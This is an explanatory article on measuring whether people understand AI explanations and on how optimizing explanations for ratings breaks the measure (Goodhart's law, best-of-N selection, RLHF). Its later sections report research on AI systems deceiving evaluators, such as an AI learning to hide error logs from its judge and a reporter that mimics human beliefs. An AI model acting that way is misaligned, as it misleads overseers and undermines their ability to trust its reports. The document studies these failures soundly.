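# Measuring whether people understand an explanation, and what happens when explanations are optimized to score well

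## What it means to measure whether someone understands

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers and developers measure a *proxy*, a quantity they can record and use in its place. Much of the work on proxies for understanding comes from explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the rest comes from psychology and education research.

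A bank might use an AI system to screen loan applications. A loan officer reads that the system rejected an applicant because his debts are too high for his income, and she says that makes sense. Her saying so is some evidence that she understood the explanation, but there are other ways to check.

### Asking, quizzing, predicting, judging

The easiest way to measure whether someone understands an explanation is to ask her. What she reports is her perceived understanding, and researchers usually measure it by having people rate their agreement with a statement. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides a questionnaire with items on whether the explanation seems complete, has enough detail and is useful for the reader's goals. The questionnaire measures "explanation satisfaction", which the paper defines as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand.

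A researcher could instead quiz her on which part of the application mattered most, or whether the system would have approved the same man with a slightly higher income. *Why not both?* (2023), a user study of AI advice, included a quiz on which input features matter in general, which mattered in one case, what change would flip the output, what the model would predict, and whether a given prediction was wrong.

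The prediction part of that quiz is often used as a test on its own, called *forward simulation*. The researcher gives the officer the next twenty applications and asks her to predict the system's verdicts. She scores a point for each prediction that matches the system's verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. The explanations' *simulatability* is how much more accurately she predicts with them than without them, though some authors use the word for the accuracy itself. Quizzes and prediction tests both measure *demonstrated understanding*, which is what a person can do on a test whose answers the researcher knows.

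The researcher can instead ask a judge, such as a credit expert or another AI model, to score the explanation without involving the officer. Hoffman and colleagues have a checklist for this too. It covers what they call "goodness", meaning qualities like clarity and precision, and they want the judges to be people who did not build the system. They separate goodness from satisfaction because an explanation can look good to an outside judge and still be no use to the person who has to work with it.

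### Understanding what, exactly?

Even a perfect score doesn't show what the officer has understood. She might understand how the AI system decides or which borrowers tend to repay, or she might know whether this particular rejection is right. Studies often don't distinguish between these.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between understanding the task, the AI system and the system's error, and represents each as a function. For a loan application *x*, the task function *f*(*x*) is the true answer (would this person repay?), the system function *g*(*x*) is the AI's output, and the error function *z*(*x*) is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. A loan officer has her own rough version of each function, and she understands a function to the extent that her version matches it. A study estimates this by counting how often her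 answers agree with the function's values.

For a yes-or-no decision, *f* and *z* are equivalent once she has seen the output. If the system rejected the man and she knows that was a mistake, she knows the right answer was to approve. Knowing *g* gives her much less. Suppose she notices that the system rejects everyone who has been in their current job for under two years. She can predict those rejections without knowing whether such people default more often. As Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a model can also pick up a spurious pattern, and a description of that pattern is then accurate about the model but wrong about the task.

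Which of the three matters depends on who the explanation is for. In Chen and colleagues' account, a loan officer mainly needs to understand the task, because she has to make good decisions. The applicant may care more about the system, and especially its errors, because he wants to know whether he can appeal. An auditor wants to know whether the system's behavior and errors comply with the law.

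Forward simulation is meant to measure understanding of the AI system, but people can also predict correctly from their knowledge of the subject. A decent loan officer will agree with a decent system on most applications, so she may predict its decisions from what she knows about lending, without learning anything from the explanations. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), a study built around predicting demand for bikes, guards against this by adding questions that general intuition about bikes cannot answer. These questions cover how the model behaves in a particular range of inputs and where it goes systematically wrong.

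A quiz measures understanding of whatever its questions cover, which makes it flexible but also easy to misreport. A quiz on credit risk measures the officer's grasp of lending, but very little of what she understands about the AI. Self-reports are vaguer. If she says "That makes sense," she could mean that she follows the sentence, that she believes the system weighs debt against income, or that she would have rejected the man herself. Chen and colleagues leave subjective measures out of their scheme. A judge's rating applies to the explanation, or to the answer if the judge has to say whether the answer is right. We can infer the officer's understanding from it only if we assume that readers learn from the explanations judges like.

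### Understanding as a set of abilities

Measuring understanding assumes that we know what "understand" means, and researchers are less sure of that than their questionnaires suggest. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) write in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that the concept still has no clear definition and that researchers rarely investigate it.

One practical way to measure understanding is to look at what a person who understands can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, sort these abilities into six clusters, ordered roughly from easy to hard. *Recognizing* is knowing what an output refers to, for example that the number on the screen is a risk score. *Assessing* is telling when an output is unreasonable. *Predicting* is anticipating what the system will do, and *intervening* is changing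 something to get a desired result, such as telling an applicant which debt to pay off before he reapplies. *Explaining* is giving the causes or the workings, and *designing* is specifying a whole system that meets the requirements.

Researchers mostly take recognizing for granted and consider designing too demanding to test, so their experiments focus on detecting errors, predicting, explaining, and putting knowledge to use. When people are learning a school subject rather than how an AI system works, putting knowledge to use usually means applying it to new problems. Researchers can check this with a *transfer test*, which gives people new material without access to the explanation or the AI.

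Baer and colleagues use this account in an experiment in which people predict a simulated AI's decisions. They treat successful prediction as evidence of understanding but say it is only one component. People can have some of these abilities without others. A person can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing its parts, whereas intervening requires reasoning backwards from the desired result to the change that would produce it. Someone can also spot an absurd output without being able to predict what the system will do next. A person who knows how a credit model works but nothing about credit might be able to explain a rejection but not say whether it was appropriate.

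A person can also fake each ability or show it by accident. The officer can repeat the explanation word for word, and because there are only two possible verdicts, she can get about half of them right by tossing a coin. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting and lucky guesses don't count as really explaining or predicting. They propose better tests, in which she puts the explanation in her own words or predicts a range of altered cases. They would rule out self-reports, which cannot distinguish feeling that one understands from having the abilities that should come with understanding.

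Speith and colleagues also consider a more philosophical objection from Krishnan, a critic of ability-based views of interpretability, that abilities look more like a consequence of understanding than understanding itself. Someone might understand an explanation but lack the words to explain it. They largely grant this, claiming only that abilities are a useful way to characterize understanding. They accept that on a stricter philosophical account any test of abilities is a fallible proxy, though such a test is still harder to satisfy than asking people to nod if they understand.

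### Trust, reliance, calibration and faithfulness

Many studies of AI advice measure trust or reliance, which are related to understanding but distinct from it. *Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is behavior, whether the person actually takes the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that one does not guarantee the other, since a person who is short of time, for example, may have to rely on a system she does not much trust. But researchers don't always use the terms this way. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 papers with user studies, describe "observed trust", which is how often people agree with the model. A paper reporting that explanations raised trust may therefore have measured agreement, rather than using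 a questionnaire to ask people about their attitudes.

*Overreliance* is following the system when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting its advice when it is right. Suppose the system is right about 90 applications in 100 and the officer accepts every verdict. She makes 90 good decisions, but she also accepts all ten errors. Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, because she has not told good advice from bad. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also count it as overreliance to hand a decision to a system that should not be making it. They warn that the concept is harder to apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because an answer may be partly right or may concern a question of taste or ethics with no agreed answer.

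*Calibration* is how well a person's confidence matches what the facts warrant. If the officer thinks the system is right 95% of the time when it is right 80% of the time, her trust is badly calibrated, even if she happens to overrule the system on the right cases this week. People can also be poorly calibrated about their own understanding, as when a reader is sure she understood and then fails the quiz.

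*Faithfulness* is a property of the explanation and does not depend on the reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the bank's system in fact rejected the man because of his postcode, the explanation about debt is plausible but unfaithful. The officer could understand all of it, pass a quiz on its contents and still be wrong about the system. Some papers call the same property "correctness" or "fidelity". In research on AI hallucination, "faithfulness" often means sticking to the user's input, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

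Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly either. Baer and colleagues describe two types of methods. In one, the researcher removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output gets worse. In the other, the researcher puts the relevant feature into artificial data and checks whether the explanation identifies it. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

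### How close to the real thing

Any of these measurements can be more or less realistic. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation that much of the field has adopted.

*Application-grounded* evaluation uses real tasks and the people who do them, such as loan officers deciding on applications or doctors making diagnoses. It measures whether the work improves, for instance whether people catch more errors. This gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. *Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A program computes some property of the explanation,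 such as how few features it mentions, and the researcher treats that number as a sign of quality.

The last of these is only as good as the earlier work connecting the number to human readers, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for kinds of explanation already tested on people. But it is fast and cheap, and by a count that Rong and colleagues cite, only about a fifth of XAI evaluations involve human subjects. A computed metric is also attractive because, once a researcher has written a proxy as a formula, finding explanations that score well on it becomes what Doshi-Velez and Kim call "squarely an optimization problem".

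### Aiming at the score

So far, the explanation has come first and the measurement second. In *optimization against a proxy*, someone instead uses the score to decide what the explanation will be.

A bank employee who knows that officers will rate the explanations may *write* with the rating in mind, cutting whatever puzzled people last time. The bank could also *select*, by producing ten versions of each explanation, collecting ratings and keeping the winner, and nobody needs to know why that version won. Or a developer could *train* the model that produces the explanations, using the ratings to adjust its internal parameters so that it scores higher on applications nobody has rated yet. Unlike selection, which only chooses among versions already produced, training changes which versions the model produces.

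This may be desirable, because if officers give high ratings to explanations that help them, chasing ratings will produce helpful explanations. But the score can also go up while understanding stays the same, which is a case of what economists call Goodhart's law. This is called *gaming*, and it can happen without anyone trying to cheat.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, explains how honest researchers might come to favor persuasive explanations over faithful ones. Herman calls an explanation method descriptive if it aims to be as faithful as possible in a given format, and persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit the user. Persuasion in this sense can be innocent, as when a researcher cuts a decision tree (a branching chart of yes-or-no questions) from 40 levels to 10 because few people could read the full one. But people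 tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, an evaluation can end up rewarding an explanation for resembling the user's mistake. Journals then publish the methods that score best and other researchers copy them, so the whole field can drift toward persuasion without anyone choosing it.

Training can have the same effect more directly. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce explanations like the ones people write, but nothing in the training ties its output to what the model actually did.

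The reader may want something different from what the score rewards. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that a person reading an explanation wants to understand how the system reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct, even when it was. Speith and colleagues mention settings where the parties' interests conflict and whoever provides the explanation may gain from giving the reader a false sense of understanding. A bank writing to an applicant who might appeal is in a similar position.

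## Theory: how selecting explanations by a score can break the score

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, he wrote about British monetary policy and observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

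Neither version explains why the measure fails or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Four ways a score can fail

Suppose the bank keeps whichever explanations its loan officers rate highest. An explanation may get a top rating partly because it is clear and partly because the officer who rated it was in a good mood. Selecting for high ratings selects for both, so the winner is usually worse than its rating suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart, and it affects every inexact measure. The effect is fairly mild, because the top-rated explanation is still the best choice given the ratings.

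In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes explanations outside the range where anyone checked the score. Among explanations of 50 to 300 words, the shorter ones might be easier to learn from. But if the bank keeps shortening them, it ends up with "Risk score too high", which is easy to follow but teaches people little. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data, and considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

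*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. If the bank orders its staff to write more, their explanations will get longer, but the staff won't know any more than before. Manheim and Garrabrant give a more direct example, a teacher who changes the grades.

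*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, the company that sold the bank its AI system wants its contract renewed. If it knows that the bank scores explanations by how well officers predict the verdicts, it can word the explanations to reveal the verdict, which is called label leakage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

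### A worked example

The harm done by selection depends on what goes into the score. Let *U* be how much an explanation improves a reader's understanding, and let *P* be its persuasiveness, meaning everything else that raises its rating, such as a confident tone. The score is *S* = *U* + *P*. Both *U* and *P* follow bell curves with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for *U* and *s* for *P*. The bank produces 100 explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, but it cannot see *U* or *P* separately.

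The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If *U* and *P* are independent, their variances add, so *S* has a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²) and the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.51 × √(1 + *s*²). On average, understanding makes up 1/(1 + *s*²) of that score, which is *U*'s share of the variance, so the winner's expected understanding is about 2.51/√(1 + *s*²).

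With *s* = 0.5 this comes to about 2.24, close to the 2.51 the bank would get if it could select on understanding directly. With *s* = 3 it comes to about 0.79. The bank still gains something, but the explanation it selects scores well mostly because it is extremely persuasive.

Now let *U* and *P* have a correlation *r*. The variance of *S* becomes 1 + *s*² + 2*rs*, the covariance between *U* and *S* becomes 1 + *rs*, and the winner's expected understanding is

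2.51 × (1 + *rs*) / √(1 + *s*² + 2*rs*).

With *s* = 3 and *r* = −0.5, the numerator is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the denominator is √7, or about 2.65. The result is about −0.47, so the bank would have done better picking an explanation at random.

| Spread of persuasiveness (*s*) | Correlation of *U* and *P* | Correlation of score and *U* | Winner's expected *U* | Winner's expected *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
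| 0.5 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.47 | 7.11 |

A negative correlation is plausible. An explanation has limited room, so sentences that reassure the reader leave less room for the exceptions. The officer may learn a lot about the system from caveats, but they may also make the explanation sound less certain.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same relationship for any goal and error that follow bell curves, provided the goal varies more than the error. The condition matters because when *s* is below 1, *rs* stays above −1, so the numerator is positive and selection always helps at least a little. When *s* is 3, any correlation below −1/3 makes the winner worse than a random pick.

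### Why checking the score first may not help

In this model, the expected understanding of the winning explanation is 2.51 times the correlation between score and understanding. A bank that measured the correlation beforehand could therefore predict this value, provided it used the same kind of explanations it later chose from.

To see how much that proviso matters, suppose the bank tests its score on explanations written by its own staff, which differ little in persuasiveness (*s* = 0.5), and finds a correlation of 0.89. It adopts the score and has a language model write hundreds of explanations in many styles, which raises *s* to 3. The correlation drops to 0.32, or to −0.19 if the more persuasive explanations also tend to be less informative. The earlier result was correct for the staff's explanations but doesn't carry over to the model's. Training makes this worse because it keeps changing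 the explanations in whatever direction raises the score.

Even when the pool of explanations stays the same, a score that correlates well with true value can overrate a rare explanation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, which we can read as three explanations. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4, but it has a feature that evaluators wrongly reward. Their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst explanation narrowly scores highest.

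Across ordinary outputs, score and true value have a correlation of about 0.88, which most researchers would consider strong. If the bank picks the best-scoring of ten explanations, the bad one usually isn't among them, and the expected true value rises from 0.74 for a random pick to 0.81. If it picks the best-scoring of a hundred, the bad one is included 87% of the time and gets the highest score whenever it is. The expected true value then falls to 0.47, well below that of a random pick.

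*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem with *best-of-N* selection, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution. Standard tests of a score average over the whole distribution, so a defect confined to that top 1% hardly affects their results.

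### Heavy tails

So far *P* has followed a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. Many real quantities have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. Suppose persuasiveness has heavy tails, understanding does not, and an explanation scores 30. A persuasiveness of 30 is rare, but an understanding of 30 is practically impossible, so the score is almost certainly due to *P* and we learn almost nothing about *U*.

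Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its overall average as the required score rises without limit. In the bank's case that average is 0, so very strong selection achieves almost nothing more than no selection. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps growing.

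Gui and colleagues work out what happens in between when true values have an upper limit. With bell-curve errors, more selection keeps helping. With somewhat heavier-tailed (Laplace) errors, the benefit levels off, and with truly heavy-tailed errors, it rises, peaks and then falls back. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, the benefit visibly declined for the heaviest tails. For less extreme heavy tails, it was still growing at 512, although the theory implies that it would eventually fall too.

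If the true value returns to average, the effort spent on selection is wasted, but selection can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, where large errors tend to go with low true values and selection drives the true value down to its minimum. Gui and colleagues show that selection can also do harm when errors follow a bell curve, if they vary most among the worst candidates. This condition seems plausible for explanations, since a bad one can be either obviously bad or very slick.

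Real scores may have heavy tails, but there's little sign that they usually do. Most of the evidence comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality, which some of their theorems require. In Gui and colleagues' tests on public collections of AI answers, selection rarely backfired in this way, and only on programming tasks. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that for a family of moderately heavy tails, best-of-N selection avoids the most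 severe failures that training can produce.

### What the judge cannot see

Replacing the loan officers in the worked example with judges who don't reward persuasiveness would not be enough, because even an ideal judge can go only by what she observes. If two explanations look the same to her, she has to give them the same score on average, even when one is true and the other is made up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score from a flawed evaluator.

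*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects RLHF. In the paper's model, a human judge sees only part of what the AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever option is better on average according to that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as though she had seen everything, so it trains the AI to do whatever *looks* most valuable to her.

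Let *J* be the true average value of the AI's behavior and *J*obs its apparent value. The gap between them, *J*obs − *J*, equals how much the judge overestimates the behavior on average minus how much she underestimates it. Suppose no behavior is both the best and the best-looking. Switching from the best behavior to the best-looking one then raises *J*obs and lowers *J*, which widens the gap, so the judge must be overestimating more or underestimating less. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, where the AI gives up real value to make its good work visible. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, assuming that what the judge sees depends only on what happened and not on chance.

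Their example is an AI that installs software and can hide its error messages from the log file the judge reads. When the log contains no message about a program, the judge can't tell whether the AI skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If she isn't suspicious enough, the AI learns during training to hide errors. In one simulation it learned this even though she thought a hidden failure was as likely as not. To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

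Both can happen with explanations. Suppose a bank's system rejects a man because of his postcode. The officer can see his debts but not the inside of the system, so she rates a false explanation about debt above the true one, which looks odd to her. An explanation might also be three pages long to demonstrate thoroughness, even though she has only two minutes to read it.

Gui and colleagues found something similar when they had four reward models choose among answers to math problems without seeing the questions. One model was most accurate when choosing among 4 answers, and about 6 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 256. But when they masked the question instead of leaving it out, the decline almost disappeared, so the missing information can't have been the whole cause.

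### Modelling what the judge believes

If part of the problem is how the judge's ratings are interpreted in training, a better interpretation might help. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could attribute the rating to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

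Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, giving the training process the judge's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behavior in any of them. The belief-aware version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because of an ambiguity that more data cannot remove. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the AI had switched off error messages, so her ratings show only an average of what she thinks of the two.

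In work that is so far only theoretical, Lang and Forré show when the ambiguity disappears. They represent the judge's belief as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", each present to some degree. Her values can be recovered if her beliefs across everything she observes vary enough to span the feature combinations that can actually occur. They also show that the developer can use a rougher model of her beliefs, as long as it is flexible enough to contain the true one.

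It also assumes that the judge's beliefs don't change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different ideas of what an AI could do changed which of its actions they preferred. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, that someone has to specify the beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended conversation.

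### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake would look fine, but the AI's internal prediction must somehow reflect the switch, or it could not have predicted the video. To find out what the AI knows, the developers train a *reporter*, an add-on that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

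They train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well. The *direct translator* looks up what the AI has inferred about the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. As long as people are right about the training cases, the two give identical answers. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

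If people make mistakes in the training cases, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. A similar problem arises for a system that learns to explain loan decisions from officers' approval. It could report what drove the decision, or it could read the file, work out what an officer would find believable, and say that. The two strategies would give the same answer on most applications, but in the postcode case the second would win more approval.

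None of this proves that training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, rejecting any proposal that has one plausible counterexample, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. In a 2024 reinforcement learning study, Wen and colleagues looked for related behavior in practice, but their results are disputed.

### Possible remedies, and what they assume

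The obvious remedy is a better-informed judge. An auditor could rerun the application with a different postcode, see the decision change, and stop rewarding the explanation about debt. This works if she can find out, with reasonable effort, the facts that determine whether the explanation is true, which seems quite realistic for a credit model.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that it holds for much more capable systems, even if people have honest AI assistants to teach them what the system knows. Training can produce a network that predicts how a protein folds, but it may be far harder to produce one that can also explain why the protein folds that way. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed human available and still be wrong wherever that human is wrong.

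Developers can also use cases where they know the answer without relying on the judge. The bank could build practice systems with a planted postcode rule and penalize any explanation that blames debt. In the vault version, a trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what happened. That catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary onlooker, but not one that simulates an onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of and misses those only the AI could think of. So this remedy depends on honesty carrying over from the cases people can check to the ones they can't.

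Changing the training objective has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator would always answer "yes" when the video looks fine. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video.

Known answers are more useful for auditing a score than for guaranteeing honesty. Gui and colleagues label a sample of candidates as correct or incorrect and check whether the top-scoring ones are correct more often than average. If they aren't, they cap the number of candidates. On data held back from the calculation, the check reliably predicted where a cap would help. The check depends on the labeled sample resembling the candidates the developer will later select from, and it can't rule out flaws too rare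 to appear in the sample.

Or one can optimize less. In the example with three explanations, choosing among ten helped and choosing among a hundred did harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, which it calls Goldilocks' law: however little information about the true goal goes into a score, some score can be useful if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough.

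RLHF usually limits optimization with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce something with an extremely high score. Its average score can then be as high as you like while the penalty stays close to zero and the model is no more useful than before.

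Limiting optimization helps only if selecting by score improves understanding at first. With *s* = 3 and a correlation of −0.5, even choosing the better-scoring of two explanations lowers expected understanding, to about −0.11. Limiting optimization also requires knowing when to stop. The bank can't tell this from the ratings, because the winning explanation's rating keeps rising after understanding has started to fall.

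## Laboratory studies of self-reported understanding and confidence

If people could tell how well they had understood something, the bank could ask its loan officers instead of quizzing them. For decades, psychologists have studied how accurately people judge their own understanding, mostly using everyday devices, short texts and lectures.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known experiments are in Rozenblit and Keil's *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) and *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Wilson) describe the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from sample explanations of a crossbow at levels 1, 4 and 7. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation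 of how each of four items works and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave another rating.

The ratings fell once people had tried to explain. Their knowledge of zippers had not declined in the meantime, so at least one of the two ratings must have been inaccurate. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49, which later researchers calculated from two of the original studies. This means the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, the average first rating is higher than about 69% of the later ones.

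General overconfidence doesn't explain the drop very well. Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop when they asked about facts (national capitals), stories (movie plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). People can check whether they know a country's capital by trying to name it. They can picture a zipper, use it and say what it's for, but they may not notice that they have never worked out what the slider does to the teeth.

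*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the wording of the question adds to the confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A person who reads the same words on a questionnaire may therefore rate how well she can use the device. Similarly, a loan officer who agrees that she understands "how the system works" might mean only that she knows where to find the risk score.

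People may also count other people's knowledge as their own. Wilson describes experiments by Sloman and Rabb (2016) in which participants read about made-up phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that they themselves could access the knowledge. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that search engines and AI could make this worse, since people may believe that a source has given them a deep explanation when it gave them a shallow one.

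The causes of the illusion are unsettled. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a larger illusion for topics people feel they ought to know about. In their 2024 experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, some under time pressure and while memorizing patterns of dots. Neither the extra mental load nor the social desirability of the topic had a direct effect on the illusion. Students in the high-load condition did worse on the memory tasks, and those who did worse showed a larger illusion, but this came from an exploratory analysis.

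### What the second rating adds

The second rating is also a self-report, so it may be lower than the first without being more accurate.

The drop in ratings might instead be regression to the mean. If some people give a very high first rating by mistake, their next rating will probably be lower even if they have learned nothing about themselves. Wilson notes that nobody had tested this directly, because researchers had never repeated the procedure within one experiment. But regression alone should also raise very low ratings, so it would lower the average only if researchers had picked items or people with unusually high first ratings. It also doesn't obviously explain why ratings fall for zippers but hardly at all for pasta.

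Ratings also fall for things people haven't explained. In Wilson's first experiment, participants rated twelve devices but explained only six, and their ratings fell further for the six they hadn't explained. A person who fails to explain a zipper learns nothing specific about some other device. She may have become more cautious in general, or have understood for the first time what the scale was meant to measure. Wilson also reports that in experiments by Meyers and colleagues (2023), people who copied out an explanation lowered their ratings too, though by less than those who wrote their own.

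Some evidence suggests that the second rating depends on what people manage to write. In earlier work, Wilson and Marsh (2023) found that the number of causal links in an explanation and how complete it seemed both predicted the size of the drop in ratings. Wilson also tested people again after a week and found that they had partly retained their lower ratings, including for new devices. Explaining then lowered their ratings again, by more than in the first session.

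### How well ratings rank explanations

Psychologists distinguish *absolute accuracy*, whether people rate their understanding too high or too low, from *relative accuracy*, whether they give higher ratings to the things they understood better. A bank choosing between two explanations may not need absolute accuracy, because if its officers all overrate their understanding of both by two points, the better explanation still gets the higher rating. The illusion of explanatory depth is mainly a failure of absolute accuracy.

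Research on *metacomprehension*, people's judgment of how well they understand what they read, measures relative accuracy directly. Each participant reads several texts, rates how well she understood each one, and takes a test on each. The researcher then correlates her ratings with her test scores. Meta-analyses have found that this correlation is positive on average, but weak.

If ratings and understanding both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the chance that the higher-rated of two explanations is also the better understood is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For a weak correlation of 0.25, that is 58%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the higher-rated explanation would be the less well understood one a third of the time.

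The bank can improve on this by asking more people, but how much it gains depends on why the ratings are wrong. If understanding has a variance of 1 across explanations, a correlation of 0.25 means that one reader's ratings have a variance of 16, of which 15 is unrelated to understanding. If all 15 comes from quirks that differ from reader to reader, averaging 100 readers reduces it to 0.15. The correlation then rises to 0.93, and the bank picks the better explanation 88% of the time.

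Now suppose 3 of the 15 comes from something that affects every reader in the same way, such as a smooth style. Averaging reduces the other 12 to 0.12 but doesn't reduce the 3. The correlation rises only to 0.49, and the bank picks correctly 66% of the time. Asking a million people would raise this to just under 67%.

### Fluency

When readers share an error, the most likely source is *fluency*, the feeling that something is easy to process. People cannot directly inspect what is in their memory, so, as Gaviria and Corredor explain, they judge what they know from cues, including how easily they took in the material and how familiar it seems.

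Fluency is often a decent cue to how much someone has learned. Material that feels hard to process usually takes longer to study, and people remember less of it. A reader may struggle with a paragraph about debt ratios because she doesn't know what a debt ratio is. But a paragraph can also feel easy because of how it is presented, and then ease is a poor guide to what she has learned.

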